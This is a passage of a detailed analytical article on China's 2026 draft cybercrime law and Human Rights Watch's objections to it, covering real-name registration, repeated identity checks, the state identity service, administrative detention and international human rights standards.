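# Human Rights Watch's criticism of China's draft cybercrime law

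## What is the draft law, and why did China's police ministry write it?

The draft Law on Cybercrime Prevention and Control is a proposed Chinese statute against online crime and the trades that supply criminals with phone cards, accounts, software and ways to move money. China's police ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, published the draft, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）*, for public comment on January 31, 2026. On March 17 the New York-based organisation Human Rights Watch said in a statement, *China* (2026), that the law would entrench censorship and surveillance, and called on governments to press Beijing to scrap the draft. The organisation accepted that some provisions address real crimes, including fraud and child pornography.

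The ministry arranged the draft's 68 articles in seven chapters.

| Chapter | Articles | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General provisions | 1–10 | Purpose, scope, responsible agencies, public education |
| 2. Management of basic network resources | 11–18 | Verified identities for phone cards, bank accounts, online accounts and lines; controls on certain devices and software |
| 3. Governance of the cybercrime ecosystem | 19–33 | Bans on helping offenders, moving criminal money, unapproved security testing, false information and fake traffic |
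| 4. Prevention duties | 34–51 | What companies must detect, block and report; AI services; online abuse; technical help for the police |
| 5. Cross-border cybercrime | 52–56 | Police cooperation, blocking of foreign services, asset freezes, entry and exit bans |
| 6. Legal liability | 57–66 | Fines, detention, blacklists, business closures, civil claims |
| 7. Supplementary provisions | 67–68 | Definition of cybercrime; starting date, still blank |

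Article 67 defines cybercrime as crime that targets networks or is committed mainly through them, and that endangers national security, public security, citizens' persons and property, "and so on". This definition describes the ministry's target but does not limit the draft's list of offences. Many of the prohibitions apply to conduct that need not be a crime, such as posting false information (article 28) or holding a large number of accounts in other people's names without good reason (article 12). Police and regulators could punish both without showing that anyone had committed a cybercrime as article 67 defines it.

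Article 4 puts the Ministry of Public Security in charge of the whole field. Many other bodies, including the telecom, financial, market and broadcasting regulators, keep their own remits but must cooperate closely with the police. The most important of them is the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, which is responsible for online content and would coordinate the blocking of illegal information from abroad under article 44. The ministry would also write much of the detail later, including the requirements for the technical help that companies owe the police (article 51) and, with the telecom regulator and others, the rules for registering sensitive software (article 15).

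Critics have objected that the police would both write and enforce the law. Youlun Nie calls that criticism "entirely valid" in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* (2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. But Nie adds that the arrangement is ordinary in China. The ministry that runs a policy area usually drafts its legislation, except for major laws that involve several departments.

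### From a ministry's draft to a law

The police ministry cannot pass the law itself, because that power belongs to China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), whose permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee, does most of the legislating between the Congress's annual meetings. *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*, a tracking page on NPC Observer, a website about the legislature, lists the ministry as the primary drafter, the State Council (China's cabinet) as the body that will submit the bill, and the Standing Committee as the body that will vote on it. The full Congress need not take part because, as NPC Observer explains elsewhere, the constitution reserves only "basic" laws for it, such as the main criminal and civil statutes, and the Standing Committee may enact the rest.

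After collecting comments, the ministry revises its text and sends it to the State Council, which approves drafts after the Ministry of Justice vets them. The State Council is one of the bodies that may propose a bill to the Standing Committee, according to China Justice Observer's *How Are Laws Made in China?* Formal deliberation begins once the bill is proposed. A law professor told the South China Morning Post, in *Hong Kong national security law*, that a bill normally goes through three rounds at the Standing Committee but can pass after one or two. A majority of the committee must approve the bill before the president promulgates it as law.

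The process has no fixed timetable. China Daily's *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (2026) gives the example of the administrative compulsion law, which the committee deliberated six times. The committee's leadership may end deliberation of a bill if serious disagreement over whether it is needed holds it up for two years. *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), China Daily's English text of the statute on lawmaking, also requires legal provisions to be "explicit, specific, issue-targeted and enforceable".

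Caixin, in *China Proposes New Law to Dismantle Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2026), reported in early February that the cybercrime draft was still at the ministerial stage, the start of this process, and had not entered the legislature. Comments were open until March 2. NPC Observer lists the law in the Standing Committee's current five-year plan and as a backup item in each annual plan from 2021 to 2025, although Caixin reported that the 2025 plan left it out.

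### Crimes and administrative offences

Much of the argument over the draft depends on a division in Chinese law between crimes and administrative offences, which has no close equivalent in most Western systems. Crimes are punished under the Criminal Law. Police investigate, prosecutors decide whether to charge, and a court tries the accused. Administrative offences are a large class of less serious acts that police or regulators punish themselves, with warnings, fines or the withdrawal of licences. The police can also detain people for short periods. Nie attributes the size of this class to the Criminal Law's high thresholds for prosecution. Chinese police, acting mostly under the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, deal with acts that Western courts would handle as misdemeanours, and some that they would handle as lower-level felonies.

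Under articles 11 and 57 of the draft, if someone rents out a bank account, the police could confiscate the rent, impose a fine and, in a serious case, detain the person for up to 15 days, all without a trial. If the person knew that the account would be used for an online crime, and the case was grave enough, prosecutors could charge them with aiding network crime, and a court could impose up to three years in prison.

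Cases also pass from the criminal system to the administrative one. In 2025 prosecutors declined to charge 347,000 people, according to *最高人民检察院工作报告* (2026), the annual report of the Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's highest prosecuting body. Prosecutors recommended administrative punishment for 141,000 people they had not charged.

Police can impose administrative detention without approval from a prosecutor or judge, but Chinese law allows people to challenge the decision afterwards. Nie's claim that the draft's penalties "inherently lack judicial review" is therefore right only about the initial decision. Article 12 of the Administrative Litigation Law, the statute on suing government bodies, allows lawsuits against administrative punishments, including detention and fines. Under the Administrative Reconsideration Law, people can also ask another authority, usually the local government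 above the agency concerned, to re-examine the decision. The ordinary deadlines are 60 days for reconsideration and six months for a lawsuit. The draft has no clause on appealing punishments, but it doesn't exclude these general statutes, so they would presumably apply.

They offer little protection against detention. Filing a challenge does not normally suspend a punishment, and courts usually take more than 15 days to rule. A detainee who appeals can ask to stay free until then, with a guarantor or a deposit, but the police decide on the request. If a court later finds the detention unlawful, it can annul the decision, and the detainee can then seek compensation. Later review is more useful for fines and business closures, because their harm is easier to reverse. Human Rights Watch worded its criticism more cautiously than Nie, complaining of account suspensions and exit bans without "meaningful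 oversight or redress provisions".

### The ministry's reasons

The ministry explained its reasons in a three-page note attached to the draft. It says that traditional crime keeps moving online and that the internet lets people in different places divide the work. Some sell what the ministry calls "materials", meaning phone cards, accounts, lines and devices that hide a user's identity. Others provide technical support, steer potential victims towards a scam, or handle the payments. Chinese officials call these suppliers the "black and grey industries", because some of their business is plainly illegal and some is borderline. A fraudster who can buy every component needs little skill, and the ministry argues that this has made cybercrime much easier to commit.

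The ministry concludes from this that punishing individual cases after the event cannot stop the spread. It wants to intervene earlier and "strengthen administrative supervision" (强化行政监管), so that the authorities find offences while they are still small. Internet companies are to act as the "first line of defence", with duties that depend on their size and technical capacity. The ministry also says that the authorities often find it hard to deal with supplier gangs because they lack a clear legal basis for doing so. It singles out payment services and the recruitment of victims as trades that the draft would regulate.

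The ministry thus chose administrative tools deliberately, at least partly because of how it diagnosed the problem. If the seller of 500 phone cards never meets the fraudster who uses them, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the seller knew of any particular crime, but a flat ban on selling the cards needs no such proof. The draft also worries people who have nothing to do with fraud, because a rule that applies before anyone has committed a crime also covers people who never will.

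The ministry says it consulted other departments several times while preparing the draft, held legal seminars, and spoke with experts from research institutes and internet companies. It does not mention consulting groups that represent users.

### How large is the problem?

The note contains no statistics, but other official sources do. Police solved 258,000 telecom and online fraud cases in 2025, a ministry spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China solves 258,000 telecom, online fraud cases in 2025* (2026). Caixin reports that the authorities also stopped 3.6 billion scam calls and 3.3 billion scam texts that year. According to police figures in Wang's *Crackdown on telecom fraud yields results* (2025), about 1.74 million cases were solved between 2021 and July 2025, or roughly 380,000 a year.

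Chinese prosecutors charged 182,000 people in 2025 with crimes committed through networks, including 69,000 for telecom and online fraud, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate. That was roughly one in eight of the about 1.4 million people prosecuted in China that year. Cases of attacks on networks themselves are far rarer. Courts concluded 9,326 cases of crimes endangering cybersecurity in five years, up 158.5 percent from the previous five, Cao reported in *Chinese courts intensify crackdown on cyber crimes* (2026).

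Some of the fraud comes from armed compounds abroad. The same prosecutors' report covers four crime families in northern Myanmar that protected scam operations by force and killed and injured Chinese citizens. Prosecutors charged 285 of their members. By the end of 2025, courts had ruled on two of the families and sentenced 16 people to immediate execution.

These numbers show that online fraud is a mass crime in China, but they are weaker evidence that existing methods have failed, because a count of solved cases measures police work as much as crime. The number of telecom fraud cases filed is a more direct measure, and the ministry announced in July 2026 that it had fallen by 15.6 percent in the first half of the year, according to Yicai's *公安部：依法打击经济金融领域违法犯罪 上半年挽回经济损失121.5亿元* (2026). The number had fallen year on year in every month since October 2025, so the decline began before the ministry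 published its draft, under the laws already in force. The ministry could fairly reply that prevention contributed to the decline, since officers visited 2.9 million people in the same six months to talk them out of suspected scams.

The number of people prosecuted for aiding network crime fell by 61.7 percent in 2025, to 31,622, which implies more than 80,000 the year before. The suppliers' trade is unlikely to have shrunk that fast. The top court, the top prosecutors and the ministry issued joint guidance on such cases during the year, and a change in charging practice probably explains some of the fall. If prosecutors now charge fewer minor helpers, the draft's new police fines and detentions would give the authorities another way to punish them, though the ministry does not make this argument in its note.

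### The laws already in force

The claim about a missing legal basis is easier to judge against the statutes that China already has. Four matter most:

- The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 covers the building, operation and use of networks in China, as its second article puts it in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It contains the basic real-name rule for online services. An amendment in force since January 2026 raised fines and, as the Library of Congress (2026) explains, extended the law to any conduct abroad that harms China's cybersecurity.
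- The Data Security Law of 2021 regulates how companies and government bodies collect, classify and trade data. DigiChina's *Translation*, which introduced an English version of the earlier draft, described it as building on the Cybersecurity Law.
- The Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of 2022 obliges phone companies, banks and internet firms to verify their customers and watch for scams, and it forbids the trade in phone cards and accounts.
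- The Criminal Law punishes hacking, damage to computer systems and the use of networks for other crimes in articles 285 to 287. Since 2015 it has also punished people who knowingly help others commit crimes online.

So the police already have a clear legal basis for punishing the sale of cards and accounts. The fraud law sets the same penalties as article 57 of the draft: a fine of one to ten times the illegal income, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $29,000) if there is little or no such income, and up to 15 days of detention in serious cases. Caixin also notes that the authorities used the aiding offence more widely from 2019 and began a national campaign against the card trade in 2020.

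The gap the ministry describes exists mainly outside fraud. Someone who sells advertising to a gambling site, or runs thousands of fake accounts to inflate a product's ratings, may fall outside the fraud law and below the Criminal Law's threshold. Under the fraud law, companies check identities and the police punish suppliers directly. The draft would extend this method to every kind of online offence. The law firm CMS finds in *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* that many provisions echo existing statutes while expanding companies' duties and risks. Human Rights Watch agrees that many of the restrictions already exist, but objects to combining them in a single police-led law.

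## What did Human Rights Watch object to, and by what standard?

Human Rights Watch investigates abuses, publishes its findings and lobbies governments to act. In *HRW Submission on the draft Cybersecurity Law* (2015), a letter to China's legislature about an earlier internet law, the organisation said it covered about 90 countries. China's foreign ministry announced sanctions against Human Rights Watch in December 2019, accusing it of encouraging violence during the protests in Hong Kong.

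The statement of March 17, 2026 came 15 days after the police ministry stopped taking comments on the cybercrime draft. It is a short piece of advocacy, and although it gives article numbers for most of its complaints, it seldom works through the wording. Human Rights Watch makes six main objections:

- Offences such as "disrupting online order" and "disseminating false information" are so vague that the government could use them to punish legitimate speech, journalism and security research.
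- Real-name registration already limits anonymous speech, and dynamic identity verification, the repeated checks required by article 16, would tie accounts to people more closely still.
- The authorities could suspend people's bank accounts and phone services, blacklist them and forbid them to leave the country, without meaningful oversight or a clear way to get the decision reversed.
- Service providers would have to monitor their users constantly, report a wide range of behaviour and help the police decrypt data, which raises the risk of mass surveillance.
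- The draft would write the blocking of foreign information into cybercrime law, along with a ban on tools that help people reach it.
- The law would apply to Chinese citizens abroad and to foreigners who serve users in China, and the authorities could freeze the assets of foreigners whose information they considered harmful.

Human Rights Watch concedes that fraud, child pornography and illicit payments are proper subjects for the police. It also acknowledges that real-name registration, the Great Firewall, the ban on unapproved VPN services and the vague vocabulary all predate the draft. It therefore objects mostly to what happens when the government gathers these controls into one law and adds to them.

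### The case against a single law

Human Rights Watch says that a single framework for telecom, internet and banking rules would make it easier for the authorities to trace a person's activity across platforms. It doesn't explain how, but several of the draft's provisions could have this effect. Phone companies, banks and social media platforms now verify their customers under several statutes and answer largely to different regulators. The draft would put the police in overall charge. Under article 7, the police must promote the sharing of cybercrime information between departments, and under article 17, all three industries could use the same state-run identity service. Under article 57, a person punished for renting out a bank account could also lose the ability to open other cards and accounts.

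However, merging existing rules would not in itself give the police new data. Chinese users already register most online accounts with a phone number tied to their legal identity, so the police can often follow a person from one service to another. The objection is stronger against the powers the draft adds, such as more frequent identity checks, and against the leading role of the police. Consolidation could even have an advantage that Human Rights Watch does not discuss, because people can find and contest a published statute more easily than scattered ministry notices. That advantage would be partly lost because the draft leaves important details to later rules.

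Yalkun Uluyol, the organisation's China researcher, sees the draft as one of a set of laws with which the authorities are closing the "remaining pockets of freedom" online. Uluyol says it reflects President Xi Jinping's efforts to extend social control, including beyond China's borders. On this view, even a modest addition matters because earlier laws have left so little freedom online. Someone could accept this argument about the direction of policy and still think that most of the draft's 68 articles change little.

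Human Rights Watch asks "concerned governments" to press China to scrap the draft. It doesn't propose amendments, though its concessions imply that some provisions may be worth keeping. Article 48, for example, would let the authorities order platforms to protect victims of online abuse, and article 50 would ban the possession of sexual material involving minors. The organisation doesn't say whether it would want these provisions in another law. It notes that the Criminal Law already punishes cybercrime, presumably to show that China could drop the draft and still prosecute cybercriminals. That is largely right for fraud, since a separate statute contains many similar provisions.

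### The test for restricting speech

Human Rights Watch measures the draft mainly against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty. Article 19 of the Declaration gives everyone the right to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers", and article 19 of the Covenant repeats that right. Because both articles cover information that crosses borders, they are an obvious standard for a law that blocks foreign websites.

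Neither document makes free expression absolute. The Covenant lets a state restrict it under three conditions, which Kaye (2018) summarised for the UN Human Rights Council in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*. David Kaye, an American law professor, was then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert whom the Council appoints to report on the subject.

The first condition is legality. The state must adopt the restriction through a regular legal process and word it precisely enough to separate lawful from unlawful speech, so that officials have limited discretion. Kaye adds that independent judges should generally oversee the restriction. The restriction must also have a legitimate aim, which under the Covenant can only be to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Finally, the state must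 demonstrate that the restriction is necessary and proportionate, meaning that it protects the relevant interest and burdens speech as little as possible.

Much of the draft would meet the requirement of a legitimate aim, since stopping fraud protects other people's rights. Article 55 is an exception, because it would allow sanctions over false information that harms China's "development interests", which are not on the list of legitimate aims. The legality requirement is harder to meet, because Article 28 forbids people to disrupt online order by publishing false information but doesn't define either disruption or false information. On necessity, the ministry's explanatory note argues for prevention in general but offers no evidence that any particular measure would reduce crime, or that a milder one would fail.

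Rather than discuss these conditions, Human Rights Watch relies on one recommendation from the 2018 report, that states should not require "proactive" monitoring or filtering of content. Kaye considered such requirements inconsistent with the right to privacy and likely to amount to censorship before publication. A company that must find illegal posts itself has to examine everyone's posts, and its safest course is to block doubtful ones before anyone reads them.

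Other parts of the same report would also have supported the organisation's case. Kaye recommended that states restrict content only on the order of an independent and impartial court, and warned that pressure on companies may lead them to remove lawful material to avoid liability. The report cited China's 2016 Cybersecurity Law as an example of vague duties backed by harsh penalties. Kaye also doubted that companies' own real-name policies prevent online abuse, and reported that these policies had exposed bloggers and activists to grave physical danger. The danger is arguably greater when the state requires real names, because users who object cannot switch to a competitor.

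A special rapporteur's recommendations do not bind any state, and these are demanding. Kaye also criticised Germany's 2017 law on illegal content on large social networks, and a European Commission recommendation that favoured active monitoring and filtering. A law can therefore fall short of the report's standard without resembling China's. The Chinese draft differs in how much content the state treats as illegal and how little chance a user has of an independent ruling.

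Human Rights Watch is too categorical about exit bans, which it says violate the right to freedom of movement. The Covenant protects the right to leave one's country, but it also permits restrictions that are lawful and necessary for aims such as public order. The ban in article 56 would follow a criminal punishment and last between six months and three years. It might be justified for someone convicted of running scams from a compound in Myanmar, but it would be much harder to justify for someone convicted over a political post.

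### Do these standards bind China?

Human Rights Watch concludes that the draft conflicts with China's "obligations" under international human rights law and violates the rights of internet users in China and abroad. The word "obligations" is a problem because China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in October 1998 but has never ratified it, as Human Rights Watch itself notes.

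Signing a treaty that requires ratification does not make a state a party to it. Under article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. China has said repeatedly that it is preparing to ratify, so it still has this duty. But the duty is limited. It does not require a signatory to comply with each article, and China could pass a restrictive law now and repeal it before ratification. One could argue that a government defeats the purpose of the Covenant if it keeps building new controls for decades after signing, but it would be difficult to make that case against a single cybercrime law.

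The Covenant does apply in Hong Kong and Macau, where it was in force before China took over from Britain and Portugal, but this is of little help against a law written mainly for the mainland.

Human Rights Watch also relies on the Universal Declaration, "whose provisions are considered reflective of customary international law". Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it, and it can bind a state that has signed no treaty. The Declaration is a resolution, so it binds states only where its provisions have become customary law. Lawyers widely accept that some have, including the bans on slavery and torture, but free expression is more disputed. The American Law Institute's influential 1987 restatement of US foreign relations law lists slavery, torture, prolonged arbitrary detention and systematic racial discrimination among the violations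 of customary law. It does not list censorship, though it includes a general category for consistent patterns of gross violations.

Human Rights Watch's sentence covers the whole Declaration, and most lawyers would not accept a claim that broad. Even if a basic right to free expression has become customary law, detailed rules such as the one against proactive monitoring have not necessarily become customary law too.

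Human Rights Watch could have found a firmer legal basis in the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which it does not mention and which China ratified in 1992. Article 13 gives children the freedom to seek, receive and impart information regardless of frontiers, and permits only restrictions that are provided by law and necessary for nearly the same aims as the Covenant's. The draft's rules on blocking and false information make no exception for people under 18, and for those users, at least, China has accepted this test as binding.

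China's constitution is another possible standard. Article 35 guarantees freedom of speech, and article 40 protects the privacy of correspondence, subject to exceptions for state security and criminal investigation. Article 1 of the draft says the law is based on the constitution. But Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute as unconstitutional. That power belongs to the legislature, and the NPC Standing Committee would be judging a law it had passed.

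So the claim of a breach is legally weak for most adult users and stronger for children. The Declaration has political force whether or not it is customary law. It is one of the agreed standards that UN member states use to examine every country's human rights record, including China's, in the Universal Periodic Review. No international court or treaty committee can rule on whether mainland China complies with the Covenant, so pressure from other governments is one of the few remedies available. Human Rights Watch's appeal to those governments therefore makes sense, even where its legal claim is too broad.

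### Other verdicts

Youlun Nie's analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, published 11 days before the statement, is harsher. Human Rights Watch accepts that the concern about crime is legitimate, but Nie calls telecom fraud and online gambling a "pretext" for suppressing unauthorised technology and the people who depend on it. The scale of online fraud in China makes it hard to believe that crime is only a pretext. Nie also argues that the draft would let the police punish people without going through the criminal courts, and this objection does not depend on the ministry's motives.

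Jeremy Daum, a Chinese law specialist at Yale, published *China's Draft Cybercrime Law* in February 2026 on China Law Translate, a website he runs. NPC Observer recommends the article and says it outlines the main new provisions and examines commentators' concerns about surveillance, censorship and jurisdiction over conduct abroad. Commentators had thus already raised these three concerns a month before Human Rights Watch spoke.

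Commentary aimed at businesses has been calmer. The law firm CMS treats the draft as a further step in strengthening China's legal framework and its cooperation with other countries. CMS says this step follows China's accession to the UN Convention against Cybercrime in October 2025, but China only signed the convention that month, which did not make it a party. The convention requires its parties to implement it consistently with their human rights obligations, but this mostly refers to duties they already have. The Chinese news outlet Caixin presented the draft much as the ministry does, as a measure against criminals' suppliers.

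A financial compliance lawyer at the Chinese firm Allbright offered some reassurance in an article by the cryptocurrency outlet Biteye, which the exchange MEXC republished. The lawyer said that many of the provisions create administrative duties, and that a breach generally leads first to an administrative penalty such as an order to rectify. That fits article 60, under which regulators would order a company to correct its failings and give it a warning or a fine. Individuals have less reason to be reassured, because under article 57 the police would go straight to confiscation and fines when someone breaks the real-name rules. Biteye, like Human Rights Watch, found the draft's reach abroad troubling.

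The Chinese government is not known to have replied to the March 17 statement. The closest thing to an official defence is the ministry's January note, which covers the separate question of why existing tools against cybercrime are not enough. Neither the note nor the draft contains the Chinese terms for privacy (隐私) or freedom of speech (言论自由).

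## How would the draft tie phones, bank accounts and online accounts to a verified person?

The draft's second chapter governs how people prove who they are to phone companies, banks and websites. Most Chinese users did this years ago, so signing up for a service would change little. The bigger change is that companies would later have to check again that the registered person is still the one using the account. Human Rights Watch says these rules would help the authorities trace people across platforms, and that people who lose access to an account would have no proper way to get it back. The draft's wording partly supports the claim about tracing, and supports the claim about redress for only some kinds of suspension.

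### How real-name registration grew

In 2002 Li Xiguang, a journalism professor at Tsinghua University, proposed that China's legislature ban anonymity online. After a public outcry, Li lost interest in the subject and called such a ban unrealistic. The government introduced most of the ban anyway over the next 15 years. Phone companies began asking new customers for identity documents in 2010. In December 2012 the NPC Standing Committee decided that people must identify themselves to get phone service, internet access or an account for publishing information. In 2015 the Cyberspace Administration of China specified that this requirement covered blogs, messaging services, forums and comment sections.

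Enforcement took longer. In 2016 the Supreme People's Procuratorate and other national bodies ordered phone companies to register the owner of every number by the end of the year and to cut off anyone who did not comply. The Cybersecurity Law, in force from June 2017, made the online rule part of a statute. Article 24 of the original text, in DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), forbids companies from providing internet access, publishing or messaging services to users who withhold their real identity.

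"Real name" refers to the company's records. Most users can still post under a nickname, and the draft would not require anyone to display a real name. But platforms have begun to show readers more about users. Several have displayed each user's province or country since 2022, and in 2023 the largest announced that they would show the real names behind accounts with more than 500,000 followers. An ordinary critic of the government is therefore anonymous to readers, but not to the platform or to police who ask it for the user's identity.

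Human Rights Watch objects to the whole system, as it did in its 2015 letter to the legislature. That letter cited a report urging governments not to require identification for access to online services. China's existing law already requires it. South Korea is the usual comparison, because it once required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted on them. Its Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012.

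### Cards, accounts and lines

Article 11 requires anyone opening a bank or payment account, or getting a phone card or Internet of Things card, to give real identity details. Internet of Things cards connect machines such as meters and vending machines to the network. The article also lists ways of "disrupting" the system, such as using forged documents, renting out a bank account or selling a phone card without formally transferring it.

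Article 31 of the National People's Congress's *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) already bans most of this and also forbids people to apply for a card or account in someone else's name. The draft adds explicit bans on illegally trading foreign cards and accounts and on using machine cards to register online accounts. It also adds an open-ended ban on "other" conduct that disrupts real-name management.

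Nie writes that the penalties would reach anyone who evades registration by using a foreign SIM card. Article 11 doesn't quite go that far. It forbids people to buy or sell foreign cards "illegally", without defining which sales are illegal. A student who comes home from Tokyo with a Japanese SIM card would not obviously break the rule, though the police could try to use the open-ended clause if the student registered Chinese accounts with the card.

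The draft is milder than the fraud law on lending a card or account, which it forbids only if the lender knows that someone will use it for an offence. The fraud law forbids "illegal" lending without mentioning knowledge, so a mother who lends her son a phone card is less sure whether she is breaking the law. But the fraud law would remain in force, so the draft would help her little unless the legislature aligned the two.

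Existing law requires companies that offer online accounts to ask users for a real identity and to refuse service without one. The main change in article 12 of the draft is that users would also have a duty to give their real identity. The police could fine a person who gave false details, or detain them in a serious case. The fraud law already punishes people who apply in another person's name, so the new risk falls mainly on those who invent an identity.

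The article also prohibits giving "technical support or help" to unblock an account that a platform has lawfully suspended. Chinese platforms suspend accounts for political posts as well as spam. The wording leaves it unclear whether a friend who helped a suspended blogger write an appeal would break the law.

Nie sees these rules as creating a "one-to-one mapping" between a person and their digital footprint, and cites the article's reference to tools that switch network addresses. That clause is narrower than Nie suggests, because it concerns people who use such tools to dodge registration checks and open accounts in bulk. One person could still hold several accounts under different nicknames, though the companies would know who owned them all.

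Article 13 applies the same approach to internet and phone lines, domain names, web hosting and app distribution. The fraud law already requires real identities for most of these services. The draft would also make customers register where a line is installed and what they use it for, and forbid them to move it without updating the record. These rules are probably aimed at gangs that hide equipment in rented flats so that calls from abroad appear to come from a local number. Taken literally, they also cover a tenant who takes a broadband line to a new flat and forgets to tell the operator.

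### Repeated checks

A criminal can get around registration by paying someone else to register. The seller opens a bank account with genuine documents, then hands over the card and password. Checks made when the account is opened cannot detect a later sale, which is the best argument for dynamic identity verification under article 16. A seller who stays in touch with the buyer can be paid to pass the later checks too, but these checks would still make bought accounts less reliable and more expensive.

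The draft would require phone companies, banks and internet firms to have a standing system for re-checking all their users' identities. They would have to check more often in high-crime areas and periods, as the authorities required, and promptly when an account showed abnormal activity. Human Rights Watch describes the checks more narrowly, as a response to high-crime areas, high-crime periods and "abnormal operations". The draft doesn't define abnormal activity or set a normal interval between checks. It also doesn't prescribe a method, so a company might ask for a code from a text message, a face scan or a visit to a branch.

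Companies already repeat identity checks under the fraud law, but mainly for cards and accounts that they suspect of involvement in fraud. The law also allows special measures for a whole region, but they must be temporary and the State Council's anti-fraud body must decide on or approve them. The draft's Article 16 contains neither limit. The authorities could order extra checks because of online gambling or false information. The draft also doesn't say who decides that an area or period is high-risk, so officials could apply the label to the weeks around a political anniversary. There is no evidence that the ministry intends this, but a requirement to publish the crime figures behind each decision would make it harder.

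Even if governments persuaded Beijing to drop the police ministry's draft cybercrime law, the internet regulator might impose much the same duty to verify users. On July 3, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft revision of its general rules for internet services. The revision would expand those rules from 27 articles to 94, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026). Mok (2026), in *Cyberspace Administration of China, Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services*, reports that this draft, too, would make providers dynamically verify users' account information.

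### The national network identity service

Article 17 would give a larger role to the national network identity service, a state-run go-between for users and websites. To join, a person downloads an app developed by the Ministry of Public Security, holds an identity card against a phone that can read its chip, scans their face and links a phone number. The app then issues a "network number", a string of letters and digits that stands for the person, and a "network certificate". When a website needs to verify the person, the service checks the certificate and reports the result. The website does not need to see a name or an identity card number.

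The ministry released a trial version of the service in June 2023, and by August 2024, 67 apps were testing it, including the shopping platform Taobao and the national railway's booking app. In May 2025 the service had 6 million users, out of about 1.1 billion people online in China, and had carried out 12.5 million checks. It formally launched on July 15, 2025, when *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), the rules issued by the ministry and five other government bodies, took effect.

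Joining the service is voluntary under the 2025 rules. Government departments and major industries must keep other ways of proving identity, and platforms must treat users who decline to join the same as those who join. If a website has to verify someone but does not need to store their identity details, the service may send only the result of the check. If the law requires the website to keep the details, the service may supply the minimum necessary, with the user's consent.

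The service may collect only the data it needs for authentication. It must not share data or use it for another purpose without separate consent, "except where laws or administrative regulations provide otherwise". This exception is important because Chinese law already requires network operators to help the police investigate crime. The rules don't list the data the service holds or specify whether it records which websites sent queries about a person and when. Such a log would show much of someone's life online. The service must tell users what data it processes and how long it keeps it, unless the law requires secrecy.

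Supporters stress the protection of personal data from companies. Zheng Fang, a professor at Tsinghua University, says that platforms will collect fewer names, identity numbers and face scans, so that personal data become "usable but not visible". This is a real benefit in China, where people complain of sales calls soon after registering on a website.

Critics are more worried about the state. When the government published the proposal in 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at the same university, compared it to installing a monitor on everyone's online behaviour, in a post that soon disappeared from the social network Weibo. Zheng's argument leaves Lao's concern unresolved, because the ministry that issued the credential would still know a user's name even if a shopping site did not. Central storage also makes a single leak more damaging. In 2022 a hacker offered for sale what appeared to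 be Shanghai police records on about a billion people.

Article 17 says that companies "may" verify users through the service, so it would not make the network number compulsory. But it omits the fraud law's statement that the state supports "voluntary" use. The ministry's note lists the service among the draft's measures and links it to a "trusted digital identity strategy", which suggests that officials want it to grow.

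The article's second paragraph goes further. It would let regulators order companies to verify users again, through the national service "or by similar means", if a card or account carried a risk of cybercrime. They could do the same for any online service that criminals had used. Criminals use every large messaging app, so a regulator could order a fresh check of an app's entire user base. The words "or by similar means" would allow companies to offer an alternative to the national service, but the draft does not guarantee users a choice. The guarantee in the 2025 rules would not be decisive, because ministerial rules rank below a statute.

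### Would it be easier to trace people across platforms?

Chinese police can already trace a person across services through their registered phone number. This fails if the person registered to the number has sold it, or if someone else has taken over the account. The draft's rules on cards and accounts, together with the repeated checks, would prevent many of these failures, so police would more often identify the person using the account instead of, for example, a farmer who sold a phone card.

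Under Article 7, the police would share information on cybercrime trends "and so on" with companies and promote exchange between government departments. The article doesn't say what "cybercrime information" includes, so departments might exchange anything from monthly statistics to lists of named suspects. It does not create a joint database of users or order companies to pool their customer records.

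Article 18 could require more data pooling than article 7. It would require companies to limit how many phone cards, bank accounts and online accounts a customer may open, in line with state rules. China already has such limits for phones and banks. The 2016 notice barred a phone company from issuing a new card to anyone who already held five of its cards, and the fraud law set up systems for counting a person's cards and bank accounts across companies. A legal cap on online accounts would go beyond the fraud law. Each platform could enforce a separate cap by counting its own accounts, but a cap across all platforms would need a shared record of who owns which accounts, which is close to what Human Rights Watch fears. The draft doesn't specify the number of accounts or which kind of cap would apply.

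The fraud law also limits how some of the information can be used. Banks, for instance, may collect the network addresses and device details of suspicious customers, but nobody may use them for anything except fighting fraud unless the customer agrees. The draft's identity chapter has no such limit. China's Personal Information Protection Law would still apply and requires government bodies to stay within their legal duties, but the draft would make those duties very broad.

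Human Rights Watch is right that tracing would become easier, but mainly because companies' records would become more accurate. Limiting what those records can be used for, as the fraud law does, would answer part of the objection without weakening the case against fraud.

### Getting an account back

Suppose a nurse sells her late mother's furniture online, and 11 strangers pay into her bank account in one evening. The bank's software flags the payments as unusual. Under article 16 the bank must promptly verify her identity, so it asks for a face scan in its app. The scan fails because her photograph is 12 years old. The bank must now restrict, suspend or end the service, and it chooses to block outgoing transfers. She objects, and the bank must promptly review the case. Once a clerk at a branch checks her identity card and confirms that she is the account holder, the bank must restore the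 service.

Article 16 lets the customer complain in a case like this, so the claim that the draft offers no redress is wrong here. But the procedure is weak. The article sets no deadline, and the company that cut the customer off also reviews the complaint. The article also omits a protection in article 32 of the fraud law, which requires companies to tell customers the reason for a restriction, how to challenge it and which documents to submit. A person who doesn't know why an account stopped working will struggle to object.

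The procedure also works only if identity is the problem. The nurse could prove who she was, but if the police suspected that the money came from a scam, her identity card would not help. Other articles would then apply:

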